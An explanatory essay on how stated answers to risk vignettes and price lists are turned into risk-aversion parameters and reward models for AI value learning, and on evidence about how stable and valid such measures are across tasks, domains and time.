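# Stated preferences about risk vignettes as a guide to value learning for AI

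## What is a risk vignette, and how would an AI learn from one?

A risk vignette is a short invented case that describes a choice, what each option could lead to and, usually, how likely each outcome is. Economists and psychologists use vignettes to learn how much risk people will accept. They are also useful to people who build AI agents, which are AI systems that act with little supervision. An agent that books someone's flights or moves their savings takes risks for that person, and a few survey questions are an easy way to find out which risks the person would want it to take. This is one part of value learning, which means inferring from human data what an AI should aim at instead of writing the aim by hand.

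A well-known vignette comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older adults. In 1992 interviewers asked respondents to suppose that they were the only earner in the family and had a good job, guaranteed to pay their current income every year for life. The interviewers then asked whether they would move to an equally good new job with a 50-50 chance of doubling the family's income and a 50-50 chance of cutting it by a third. Respondents who said yes heard the same question with a cut of half, and those who said no heard it with a cut of 20 percent.

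Suppose a respondent turns down the first new job and accepts the milder one. Some years later, an AI assistant that can read her survey answers has to choose a pension fund for her and, a month later, a flight. Her two answers suggest that she is cautious, but to make these choices the assistant needs to know how cautious she is, and about what.

Researchers have begun to give AI models the same kind of case. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) casts the model as a senior manager of a pension fund for schoolteachers. One investment should return 5.5 percent a year for a decade, and the other has even chances of returning 12 percent or 2 percent. The arithmetic that follows is the same for people and AI models.

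### From an answer to a number

Removing the job and the family from the vignette leaves a lottery, an option that consists only of payoffs and their probabilities. The expected value of a lottery is its average payoff, weighted by probability. If her current income counts as 1, the first new job has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 1.33. She turned it down even though it pays a third more on average than her current job.

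Expected value doesn't reflect how far apart the outcomes are. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare two coin flips. In the first, you win 10 on heads and lose 1 on tails. In the second, you win 1,000,010 on heads and lose 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, deals with this by averaging something other than the payoffs. Each outcome x has a utility u(x), a number for how much the person values it, and an option's expected utility is

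EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where the p's are the probabilities. The person picks the option with the larger total. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, u flattens out as the amounts grow, and losing $100 takes away more utility than winning $100 adds. Someone with such a curve is risk-averse and will give up some expected value for more certainty. A straight line describes a risk-neutral person, who goes by expected value alone, and a curve that steepens describes a risk-seeking one. A person's risk attitude is how much expected value she gives up to avoid uncertainty, or pays to take it on.

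Economists often measure that amount with a multiple price list, a menu of paired lotteries in which one feature changes from row to row. Many later researchers adapted the version in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount, and that chance rises from 1/10 in the first row to 10/10 in the last. Participants choose A or B in all ten rows. The experimenters then draw one row at random and play out the option the participant chose in that row.

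| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | r at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | $1.640 | $0.475 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 2/10 | $1.680 | $0.850 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 3/10 | $1.720 | $1.225 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 4/10 | $1.760 | $1.600 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 5/10 | $1.800 | $1.975 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6/10 | $1.840 | $2.350 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 7/10 | $1.880 | $2.725 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 8/10 | $1.920 | $3.100 | 0.97 |
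| 9 | 9/10 | $1.960 | $3.475 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 10/10 | $2.000 | $3.850 | none |

In row 1, the safer option, A, pays $1.17 more on average than the riskier option, B. The difference falls to 16 cents by row 4, and from row 5 onward B pays more on average. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A in the first four rows and B in the last six. A risk-averse person switches later, but even the most risk-averse should choose B by row 10, where it pays a certain $3.85 and A pays a certain $2.00.

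The last column needs a formula for u. Holt and Laury use

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

with the natural logarithm in its place when r is exactly 1. The single number r fixes how sharply the curve bends. At r = 0 utility equals the payoff and the person is risk-neutral. Positive values mean risk aversion, and negative values mean risk seeking.

Suppose someone has r = 0.5, so her utility is twice the square root of the payoff. In row 6, A has an expected utility of 2.71 and B has 2.61, so she still takes A, although B pays 51 cents more on average. In row 7, the figures are 2.74 for A and 2.94 for B, so she switches to B after six safe choices.

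An experimenter works backwards from a person's choices to estimate r. An r of 0.5 produces six safe choices, but so do other values. The two options tie in row 6 when r is 0.41 and in row 7 when r is 0.68, so a person who took A in row 6 and B in row 7 has an r between those figures. The list always gives a range. Four safe choices put r between −0.15 and 0.15, and nine put it anywhere above 1.37.

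The value of r is easier to interpret when converted into money. For the person with r = 0.5, the riskier option in row 5 is worth the same as receiving about $1.30 for certain, which economists call the option's certainty equivalent. Its expected value is $1.975, so she would give up about 68 cents on average to avoid the uncertainty.

Some answers do not fit any r. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of 212 participants switched to B and later went back to A. Holt and Laury used the total number of A choices for every participant, since even these 28 usually had a clear dividing point with a few stray answers around it. The formula also makes the stronger assumption that a person will switch in the same row if every payoff is multiplied by twenty, because the factor cancels out. Holt and Laury tested this by raising the payoffs, sometimes with real money and sometimes with hypothetical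 sums.

The job vignette yields an r by the same steps. Sahm (2007), in *Stability of Risk Preference*, treats lifetime income as the amount a person can consume, sets other wealth aside, and finds the r at which the safe job and the new job tie. For a cut of a third the tie comes at r = 2, which is easy to check: u(x) is then −1/x, the current job has a utility of −1, and the new job has 0.5 × (−1/2) + 0.5 × (−3/2), which is also −1. The respondent who refused that job and accepted a cut of a fifth has an r between 2 and about 3.7. (Sahm reports the reciprocal, a risk tolerance between 0.27 and 0.50.)

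We can test whether one r describes all of this respondent's choices. If it does, she would take the safer option in nine of Holt and Laury's ten rows. She would even turn down a 90 percent chance of $3.85 and a 10 percent chance of ten cents for two dollars or slightly less. She might do so, but her job answers imply it only if the theory holds for her and she has the same attitude to risk with small sums as with lifetime income.

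There are reasons to doubt the first of those conditions even before collecting any data. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a person may prefer a small certain sum to a chance of a much larger one because she wants a sure thing, or because she has little use for the larger sum. Either reason bends the curve, and r measures only how much it bends. The French economist Maurice Allais raised a more basic difficulty in 1953. A person might well choose a certain $1 million over a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also choose a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If u(1), u(5) and u(0) are the utilities of the three prizes, her first choice requires 0.11u(1) to be greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and her second choice requires it to be smaller. No utility curve allows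 both, so no value of r can describe her preferences.

Clatterbuck and colleagues respond by treating risk attitude as a third ingredient of choice, alongside what people value and what they believe. In one theory they describe, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a risk-averse person gives the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability. For example, a coin flip that pays $200 or costs $100 has an expected value of $50. If she weights the half chance of the extra $300 as only a quarter (0.5 squared), the flip is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, to her. She therefore declines because of how she weighs the odds, even if her utility for money is a straight line.

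### From comparisons to a reward model

A developer could write a value of r, or one of these weightings, into an agent's objective. The developer could also skip the theory of risk and use machine learning to estimate what the user wants directly from data. Clatterbuck and colleagues sort this data into three kinds: recorded behaviour, which an AI can imitate; instructions in plain language, such as "be careful with my savings"; and ratings of options. Answers to risk vignettes are usually ratings.

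Ratings are also the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a common way to train AI models on people's judgments. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the outputs that people pick, and developers then train the AI to produce outputs that score well. The standard reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), derives from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

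P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the scores of options A and B. If the scores are equal, the probability that people prefer A is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and to about 88 percent if it is higher by 2.

Training infers the scores from the choices. For each pair, the training procedure penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred option scored 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower, and the procedure adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of utility. Adding 100 to both scores leaves every probability unchanged, so only the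 differences have a meaning. Statisticians therefore have to fix the scale by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the scores of all the items add up to zero.

If 70 out of 100 people keep the safe job in the job vignette and 30 take the new one, the reward model should score the safe job about 0.85 higher. That figure could come from a hundred people who all waver and lean slightly towards safety, or from 70 who would never gamble with their income and 30 who would do it gladly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an interpretation closer to the second. In it, every response has one definite utility, each annotator sees that utility through a personal bias and then chooses without any randomness, and the data vary because of which annotator happened to answer.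 Unlike an r from a price list, which describes one person, a score from pooled comparisons doesn't describe anyone in particular.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions. Preferences are transitive, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. One number captures everything that matters about an option, only the difference between two numbers affects the choice, and annotators have no individual quirks that carry over from one pair to the next. The book adds that real data often violate these assumptions. For risk vignettes, the most important assumption underlies all of these, that a fixed utility existed before anyone asked the question and the answer is a noisy reading of it. The formula can fit scores to answers just as easily if, as some psychologists hold, people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever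 the question brings to mind.

The reward model also contains no r. It is a neural network that scores text, and it learns whatever features of the text go with the preferred answers. In the job vignette, the safe option is described as "guaranteed" and has no bad outcome. Because these two features always appear together, we can't tell from the answers which one people cared about, and a network trained on this vignette alone could learn to favour either. It might then prefer any option described as guaranteed, however poor.

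Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, use direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They begin with written descriptions of invented people and have a language model label each person as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. For a risk-seeking person, the preferred text might be a line about the thrill of risky bets, and the rejected text a line about liking lower-risk options. The pairs contain only general remarks about risk, with no odds or payoffs. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also use further training to give a model a chosen risk attitude. Developers who do this still have to establish that the attitude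 is the user's own in the situation where the model will act.

### The traveller's hours

In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a travel assistant compares two itineraries. The one with the long layover takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. The one with the short layover takes 8 hours if all goes well, which has probability 0.4, and 20 hours if something goes wrong, which has probability 0.6. Both average 15.2 hours, so the assistant can't choose between them on expected travel time alone.

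A user's r for dollars doesn't tell an assistant which layover suits her, because the value of an hour depends on what she needs it for. Suppose the assistant knows from a price list that her r is 0.5, converts hours into dollars at a flat rate and applies the formula. Any positive r then favours the long layover, because the averages are equal and the long layover has the smaller spread. But the flat rate treats every hour as equally valuable. A traveller with a dinner nine hours after departure gains nothing from arriving after 14 hours instead of 16, and only the short layover gives her a chance of being there. A traveller whose last train home leaves 17 hours after departure will certainly catch it with the long layover and will probably miss it with the short one. These two people could give identical answers on all ten rows of the price list, which measures only how they value money.

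An assistant that acts on its user's answers to a vignette relies on several inferences, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

- She would give the same answer if someone asked her again next year.
- She would give the same answer to another wording of the same gamble. In 1998 the Health and Retirement Study rewrote its question so that a doctor advises the respondent to move because of allergies, and both jobs are new. The odds and the incomes stayed as they were, but a refusal could no longer come from reluctance to leave a familiar job.
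- She would choose the same way if her income really depended on it.
- Her attitude to risks with income is also her attitude to risks with travel time, health or safety.
- She would want an AI acting in her place to take the risks that she would take herself. A job for life is one gamble. An assistant that books a hundred trips takes a hundred small ones, whose good and bad results partly cancel out, and she may want it to be bolder for that reason.

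The last of these depends on what counts as her preference. Her stated preference is what she says she prefers or would choose, whether in a survey, a rating or an instruction to the assistant. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers from choices that have consequences for her. Her considered preference, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call a deep preference, is what she would want with full information and time to reflect. The three can differ for a single flight. She may tell the assistant that she hates tight connections, but regularly book them because they are cheaper. Once she has seen how often they fail, she may decide on reflection that she wants them only when she has nothing important to get to after landing. A vignette elicits a stated preference, so a reward model trained on vignettes can learn only from stated preferences.

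The concepts of reliability and validity, from the study of measurement, help to separate these problems. A measure is reliable if it repeats its result. Mikaelson and colleagues borrow two versions of this idea from psychology: test-retest reliability, where the same question gets the same answer on different occasions, and parallel-forms reliability, where different versions of a question that should measure the same thing agree. The first two inferences in the list are about reliability. The rest are mostly about validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. The old job question shows how a measure can be reliable without being valid. A respondent who dislikes changing jobs might refuse every new job in every survey year, and her answers would then be a reliable record of how she feels about changing jobs rather than of what the question was meant to measure.

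Validity also depends on which preferences the assistant is meant to follow. If it is meant to follow stated preferences, an honest and stable answer to a question about flights is close to a direct measure of them. To check the answer against revealed preferences, somebody has to compare it with trips she actually booked. Considered preferences are the hardest to check, because no record of them exists until she has the information and has reflected on it. Mikaelson and colleagues see a related gap in their tests of AI models, where a model's choices between lotteries don't guarantee how it will act as an agent.

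## Does one person's measured attitude to risk stay the same?

An assistant can rely on the r from a price list only if another reasonable method would have given about the same r for the same person. Economists have tested this many times by giving the same people several tasks, and the results usually differ between tasks. Pedroni and colleagues called this the risk elicitation puzzle in 2017. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) reports that Pedroni's team compared people's choices across six tasks and still found substantial differences after controlling for measurement error and participants' skill with numbers. The team also found no support for the idea that each person follows one theory of choice, such as expected utility, across tasks.

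### Four tasks, four answers

Holzmeister and Stefan ran their own experiment with 198 students in Innsbruck, who completed four tasks in random order:

- A bomb hides in one of 100 boxes. The computer collects a box every second, each worth 50 cents, until the participant stops it. If the bomb turns out to be in a collected box, she gets nothing.
- A gamble pays €15 or €5, and the participant chooses between it and a certain amount that rises from row to row.
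- Holt and Laury's price list appears with payoffs five times as large.
- A menu offers six coin flips, from a certain €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing, and the participant picks one.

A risk-neutral participant would expect to earn about €12 in any of the tasks. The experimenters picked one task at random and paid the participant what they had earned in it.

Students who took more risk in one task tended to take more in the others, but the rank correlations were only between 0.22 and 0.37. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tasks put people in exactly the same order, and 0 if the two orders have nothing to do with each other.) There is a handy way to read such figures. Pick two people at random. If scores on both measures follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the chance that the person who looks bolder on one measure also looks bolder on the other is

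1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

At a correlation of 0.3 that comes to about 60 percent, and a coin toss would get 50.

The overall level of caution also varied between tasks. When Holzmeister and Stefan fitted a single r to everyone's choices in each task, they got 0.39 for the menu of coin flips, 0.60 for the price list, 0.63 for the bomb task and 0.84 for the choices between a gamble and a certain amount. On Holt and Laury's original list, someone with an r of 0.39 makes five safe choices and someone with an r of 0.84 makes seven.

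Some of this disagreement comes from how the tasks work. Crosetto and Filippin (2016), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, simulated choices in four tasks and found that the mechanics alone make the estimates differ. Estimates from real participants differed by more than the simulations could explain.

For value learning, a change in how people rank against each other is a worse problem than a change in their average. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara have r's of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a price list. If another task gives them 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, a developer can measure the shift of 0.3 once, in a sample of people who do both tasks, and subtract it from everyone's result. She still has to decide which of the two levels is right, but with either one the agent will pick the safest pension fund for Cara and the riskiest for Ana. Now suppose the other task gives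 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The average hasn't changed, but no single correction would make the two tasks agree, and an agent that relied on the second would be most careful with the money of Ana, who looked boldest on the first. That would be acceptable to a developer who wanted one attitude for all users, but not to one who wanted an agent to fit each user.

Holzmeister and Stefan point out that the correlation between two tasks can overstate or understate how consistent people are. If half the participants collect 60 boxes in the bomb task and pick the third coin flip on the menu, while the other half collect 70 boxes and pick the fourth, the correlation is a perfect 1, although everyone is risk-seeking with the boxes and risk-averse with the coins. People whose r is the same in both tasks can also produce a correlation near zero, because each task sorts them into a few wide ranges of r and the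 ranges differ between tasks.

To get around this, they turned each choice into its range of r and counted how many of the six pairs of tasks gave each person overlapping ranges. The average was 2.8, compared with 1.3 for simulated participants who chose completely at random. Other simulated participants had each choice drawn separately from the choices real people had made in that task, so nothing carried over from one task to the next. Yet their scores had much the same distribution as those of the real students.

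The students seem to have known what they were doing. After each task, they rated how risky their decision had been, and these ratings tracked the estimates of r across the tasks. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore object to calling the behaviour inconsistent. It is inconsistent only if each person has one stable attitude and all four tasks measure it, and nobody can test either assumption without taking the other for granted. This question matters less to a developer than to a theorist, because an r from one task is a poor guide to what the person will do in the next, whether the tasks measure one attitude badly or bring out several.

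### What people say about themselves

All four of those tasks involve gambles for money. Researchers can also ask people how they feel about risk, or what risky things they do. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures in a daylong session. Some were self-descriptions, such as whether they were generally risk-taking or how likely they would be to go white-water rafting. Others were reports of habits, such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The rest came from tasks, most of them paid, including a price list and a game of pumping up a virtual balloon.

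Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sorted measures the same way but on a far larger scale. They pooled data on 358 measures and 579,114 people from 33 long-running surveys and studies. The table gives the average correlation between different measures of risk-taking in each work.

| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
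|---|---|---|
| Two self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two reports of habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Self-description and habits | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Self-description and task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Habits and task | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

At a correlation of 0.06, whichever of two people describes herself as bolder is also bolder in a task about 52 percent of the time. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) repeats a common rule of thumb that measures meant to capture the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher. No row of the table reaches that level. Frey and colleagues also ranked all 1,507 people on every measure and averaged each person's ranks. If the tasks had picked out the same people as risk-takers, some people would have had high average ranks and others low ones. Instead, the average ranks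 from the tasks looked almost exactly as they would if each task had ranked people at random.

Noise alone doesn't seem to explain these figures, although it weakens correlations even between measures that capture the same thing. The usual correction divides the correlation between two measures by the geometric mean of their reliabilities. With the average reliabilities that Frey and colleagues found, 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for tasks, the 0.06 rises to only about 0.11. Frey and colleagues applied the correction to every pair of measures, and the gap between tasks and self-descriptions persisted. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well they agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether the two measures were of the same kind and about the same area of life.

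Risk vignettes with stated odds belong with tasks, the less stable kind of measure. Bagaïni and colleagues count as a task any choice between options with different chances of gaining or losing money, real or hypothetical, which includes the job question from the Health and Retirement Study. A vignette without odds, like the one about rafting, is closer to a self-description.

Frey and colleagues found that self-descriptions and reported habits share a general factor, a single underlying score that helps predict a person's answers on many measures. This factor had little or nothing to do with the tasks. It was also modest, as the correlations suggest. The full statistical model explained 31 percent of the variation in the data, and the general factor accounted for 61 percent of that, or about a fifth of the total.

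A vague question picks up more of a general attitude than a careful task does. Frey and colleagues suggest this is because people answer vague questions by recalling what they have done in ordinary life, and they recall much the same episodes each time. A task gives them nothing to recall, so they may have to construct a preference on the spot from the layout, wording and numbers, all of which differ between tasks.

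### Money, health and the motorway

Clatterbuck and colleagues' example of a traveller with two possible layovers raised the question of whether caution about money predicts caution about time. The best-known evidence on how risk attitudes carry over between areas of life comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, used its 2004 wave, which covered 22,019 people. Interviewers asked them how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then asked the same about driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, health, and career.

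The answers correlated at around 0.5 from one area to another, so the bolder of two people in one area is also the bolder in another about two times in three. Dohmen and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the six answers that accounts for the most variation in them. That sum accounted for about 60 percent. This figure adds little evidence for a common trait because it mostly restates the correlations. If all six answers correlated at 0.5 with one another, the first component would have to account for (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6 of the variation, or 58 percent.

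Other findings also support a general trait. Women reported less willingness than men to take risks in all five areas, older people less than younger people, and shorter people less than taller people. People who gave higher answers to the general question were also more likely to own stocks, play sports, work for themselves and smoke.

Some of the remaining variation, about 40 percent of the total, is surely noise. Some may be real differences in attitude, as in someone who is careful with her savings and reckless on a bicycle. Dohmen and colleagues suggest that people may also disagree about how dangerous each area is. A man may report little willingness to take risks on the road because he thinks driving is deadly, and he might be quite bold if he knew the accident figures. An assistant should treat him differently from someone who knows the figures and still wants to be careful, but both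 could answer 2 out of 10. The common part of the variation could also be smaller than it looks, because all six questions use the same wording and scale, and some people may simply like high numbers.

Questions about risk in a particular area best predicted behavior in that area. An answer one standard deviation higher on the financial question was associated with a 34 percent higher probability of owning stocks, and the same difference on the career question with a 43 percent higher probability of being self-employed. The questions predicted behavior in other areas less well. For example, willingness to take risks in sports had no relation to self-employment.

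The same survey included a question close to a risk vignette, which asked people how much of €100,000 they would put into an asset with equal chances of doubling and of losing half its value. Their answers predicted whether they owned stocks, but not whether they smoked or worked for themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005) used this weakness to question economists' preoccupation with lotteries as a measure of risk attitude. A vignette with explicit odds gives everyone the same beliefs about the danger, which the general question can't do, but it seems to measure mainly how people feel about gambling with money. An assistant that has only its user's answers to the job question therefore has a reason to trust them more for the pension fund than for the flight.

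Dohmen and colleagues also checked the general question against real choices. They asked it of a separate sample of 450 Germans, who then chose between an even chance of €300 and a series of certain amounts, with one participant in seven receiving the money. People who called themselves more willing to take risks required larger certain amounts to give up the gamble, and the relation was significant at the 1 percent level. This result can be consistent with the near-zero correlation that Frey and colleagues found, because in a sample of 450 a correlation of about 0.12 is enough for significance at that level. A correlation that small would tell an assistant very little about one user.

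### The same question on another day

Frey and colleagues brought 109 of their participants back after six months and repeated all 39 measures. The first and second results correlated at 0.68 on average for self-descriptions, 0.65 for habits and 0.46 for tasks. The general factor was much more stable than the average self-description, with a correlation of 0.85.

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability a little differently, as the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for habits and only 0.25 for tasks, which means that about three quarters of the variation between people on a typical task is noise. The tasks were less reliable than questionnaires about mood. Among the tasks, reliability was 0.33 for investment choices and 0.21 for insurance choices. Questions about smoking reached 0.91, no doubt partly because people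 who smoke this year tend to smoke next year.

People also change over the years, and the correlation between their first and later answers falls as the gap gets longer. For self-descriptions, the correlation is highest in middle age. If an assistant has self-descriptions that two users gave ten years ago, it should trust those of the user who was 50 at the time more than those of the user who was 20.

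Averaging repeated measurements should reduce noise. By the standard formula, which assumes independent errors, a task with a reliability of 0.25 needs twelve repeats to reach 0.8, and a self-description with 0.61 needs three. But there is some evidence that the errors are not independent. Frey and colleagues found that several lottery tasks shared a factor separate from the general one. This factor was not much steadier over six months than the single tasks, as it should have been if each task were a noisy reading of one stable attitude to lotteries. They suspect that it reflects a passing state of mind.

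### Choosing between kidney patients

The closest look at how one person's answers vary from day to day comes from research on moral choices. People who design AI for hospitals want to know which of two patients the public thinks should get a scarce kidney. The questions have the same form as the comparisons used to train a reward model, and researchers fit the answers with the same Bradley-Terry formula. But the questions are not about risk. The first set of studies included no probabilities, and in the second, only one of the eight facts about each patient was a probability, the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The studies therefore measure how steady people are when they weigh one consideration against another, and their attitude to risk could be more or less steady than that.

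In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 were the same in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The two studies were small, with 19 and 52 participants after exclusions.

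For every repeated case, the researchers calculated response stability, the percentage of times that a person gave her more frequent answer. It ranges from 50 to 100 percent. Even someone who saw a case six times and tossed a coin each time would score about 66 percent on average.

People were at least 99 percent stable on cases where nearly everyone agreed who should get the kidney, and between 85 and 90 percent stable on cases that divided participants. In one of the divisive cases, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting for five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, had been waiting for three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose A 53 percent of the time, and the average participant went against her own usual answer about one time in seven. Only 5 of the 52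 people in the larger study were perfectly stable on all six cases.

The best predictor of an inconsistent choice was how close the two patients were. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, added up a score for both patients, and found that people wavered most when the scores were nearly equal. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. When participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2 percent of the time, and they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

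This makes it harder to learn preferences efficiently, because close calls are the most informative. If someone prefers a patient who is better in every way, a developer learns almost nothing about her priorities. Likewise, the most informative row of a price list is the one where she switches from one option to the other.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with more people. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session included the same six cases twice. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were most consistent when one fact favoured one patient and the remaining seven favoured the other.

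Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether the reasoning behind the answers had changed. To find out, they fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Their measure, model stability, is the agreement between the two sets of predictions beyond what chance would produce:

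(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80 percent of the comparisons and would agree on 50 percent by chance, model stability is 0.6. Model stability can detect a change that response stability does not. For example, a person might give the same answers to all six repeated cases but care more about waiting time than she did last week.

Boerstler and colleagues had already made a simpler comparison of this kind. In their larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of comparisons, and models of different people agreed on about 73 percent. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model was trained on at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even when Boerstler and colleagues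 simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without mistakes, the models agreed on only 89 percent.

They suggested that the remaining gap of 9 points arises because people change how they decide from one session to the next. It could equally arise because people keep the same priorities but apply them a bit unreliably, which the simulated participants never did. Keswani and colleagues have slightly better evidence of real change. In their data, models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which noise alone wouldn't produce, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

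### Change of mind or noise?

People with unstable answers are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on both measures and compared the 153 who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. With a single language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model did worse for all participants. For the unstable group, the networks trained on single sessions also tended to get worse as time passed. More training can't remove all of this error. If a person goes against her usual answer one time in seven, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong one time in seven.

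How a developer should treat unstable answers depends on why they vary. Suppose one person sees a case six times and chooses A, A, A, B, B, B, while another chooses A, B, A, B, A, B. Both have a response stability of 50 percent. The first person may have changed her mind, in which case the developer should learn from her last three answers. The second looks undecided, and the developer would do better to treat the case as a tie. Keswani and colleagues mention methods for both situations, some that give recent answers more weight and others that are robust to noise. If the developer picks the wrong one, the model will either fit random variation or reflect views that people have given up.

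The order of the answers helps to explain why a person's choices changed, but it isn't conclusive. Participants with stable answers came to rely more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired by the third session and stopped reading the other facts. An AI should follow the new pattern in the first case and ignore it in the second, but it can't tell which case it is from the choices alone. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time without any change in her priorities.

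Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, however many sessions they cover. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

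## Do people choose differently when they experience a risk instead of reading about it?

Living with a risk may also change how a person answers the same question about it. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough will read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows this figure too, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to explain why doctors and parents may disagree about a vaccine even when they have the same statistics.

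A risk vignette states the odds instead of letting people learn them by sampling outcomes. If people choose differently after sampling, psychologists call the difference a description-experience gap.

### Two buttons

To study experience in the laboratory, experimenters replace each written lottery with a button on a screen. One button might pay 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while the other always pays 3, but the participant starts out knowing none of this. Each time she presses a button, the computer draws one outcome at random with the right odds and shows it to her. There are three versions of the experiment:

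- In the sampling version, she can press both buttons as often as she likes without winning or losing anything. When she has seen enough, she picks one button for a single draw that counts.
- In the partial-feedback version, every press counts from the start, and she sees only what the button she pressed has paid. If she tries the other button to learn about it, she gives up a draw from the one that has done better so far.
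- In the full-feedback version, every press counts, but the computer also shows what the other button would have paid. She can learn about both without giving anything up.

A second group reads the payoffs and probabilities and chooses in the ordinary way. (Researchers have also adapted these tests for language models, as in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026).)

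Hertwig and colleagues ran the sampling version with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them sampled and half read descriptions. Each point was worth 2 cents, and everyone played out their choices for money. Four of the six problems offered a gamble against a certain amount:

| Gamble | Certain alternative | Readers who gambled | Samplers who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
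| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

Every gamble in the table has one unlikely outcome. In the first row, it is the 20 percent chance of winning nothing, which put off most readers but few samplers. In the second row, it is the win of 32, which attracted about half of the readers and a fifth of the samplers. In all four rows, including those with losses, samplers chose as if they gave the unlikely outcome less weight than readers did.

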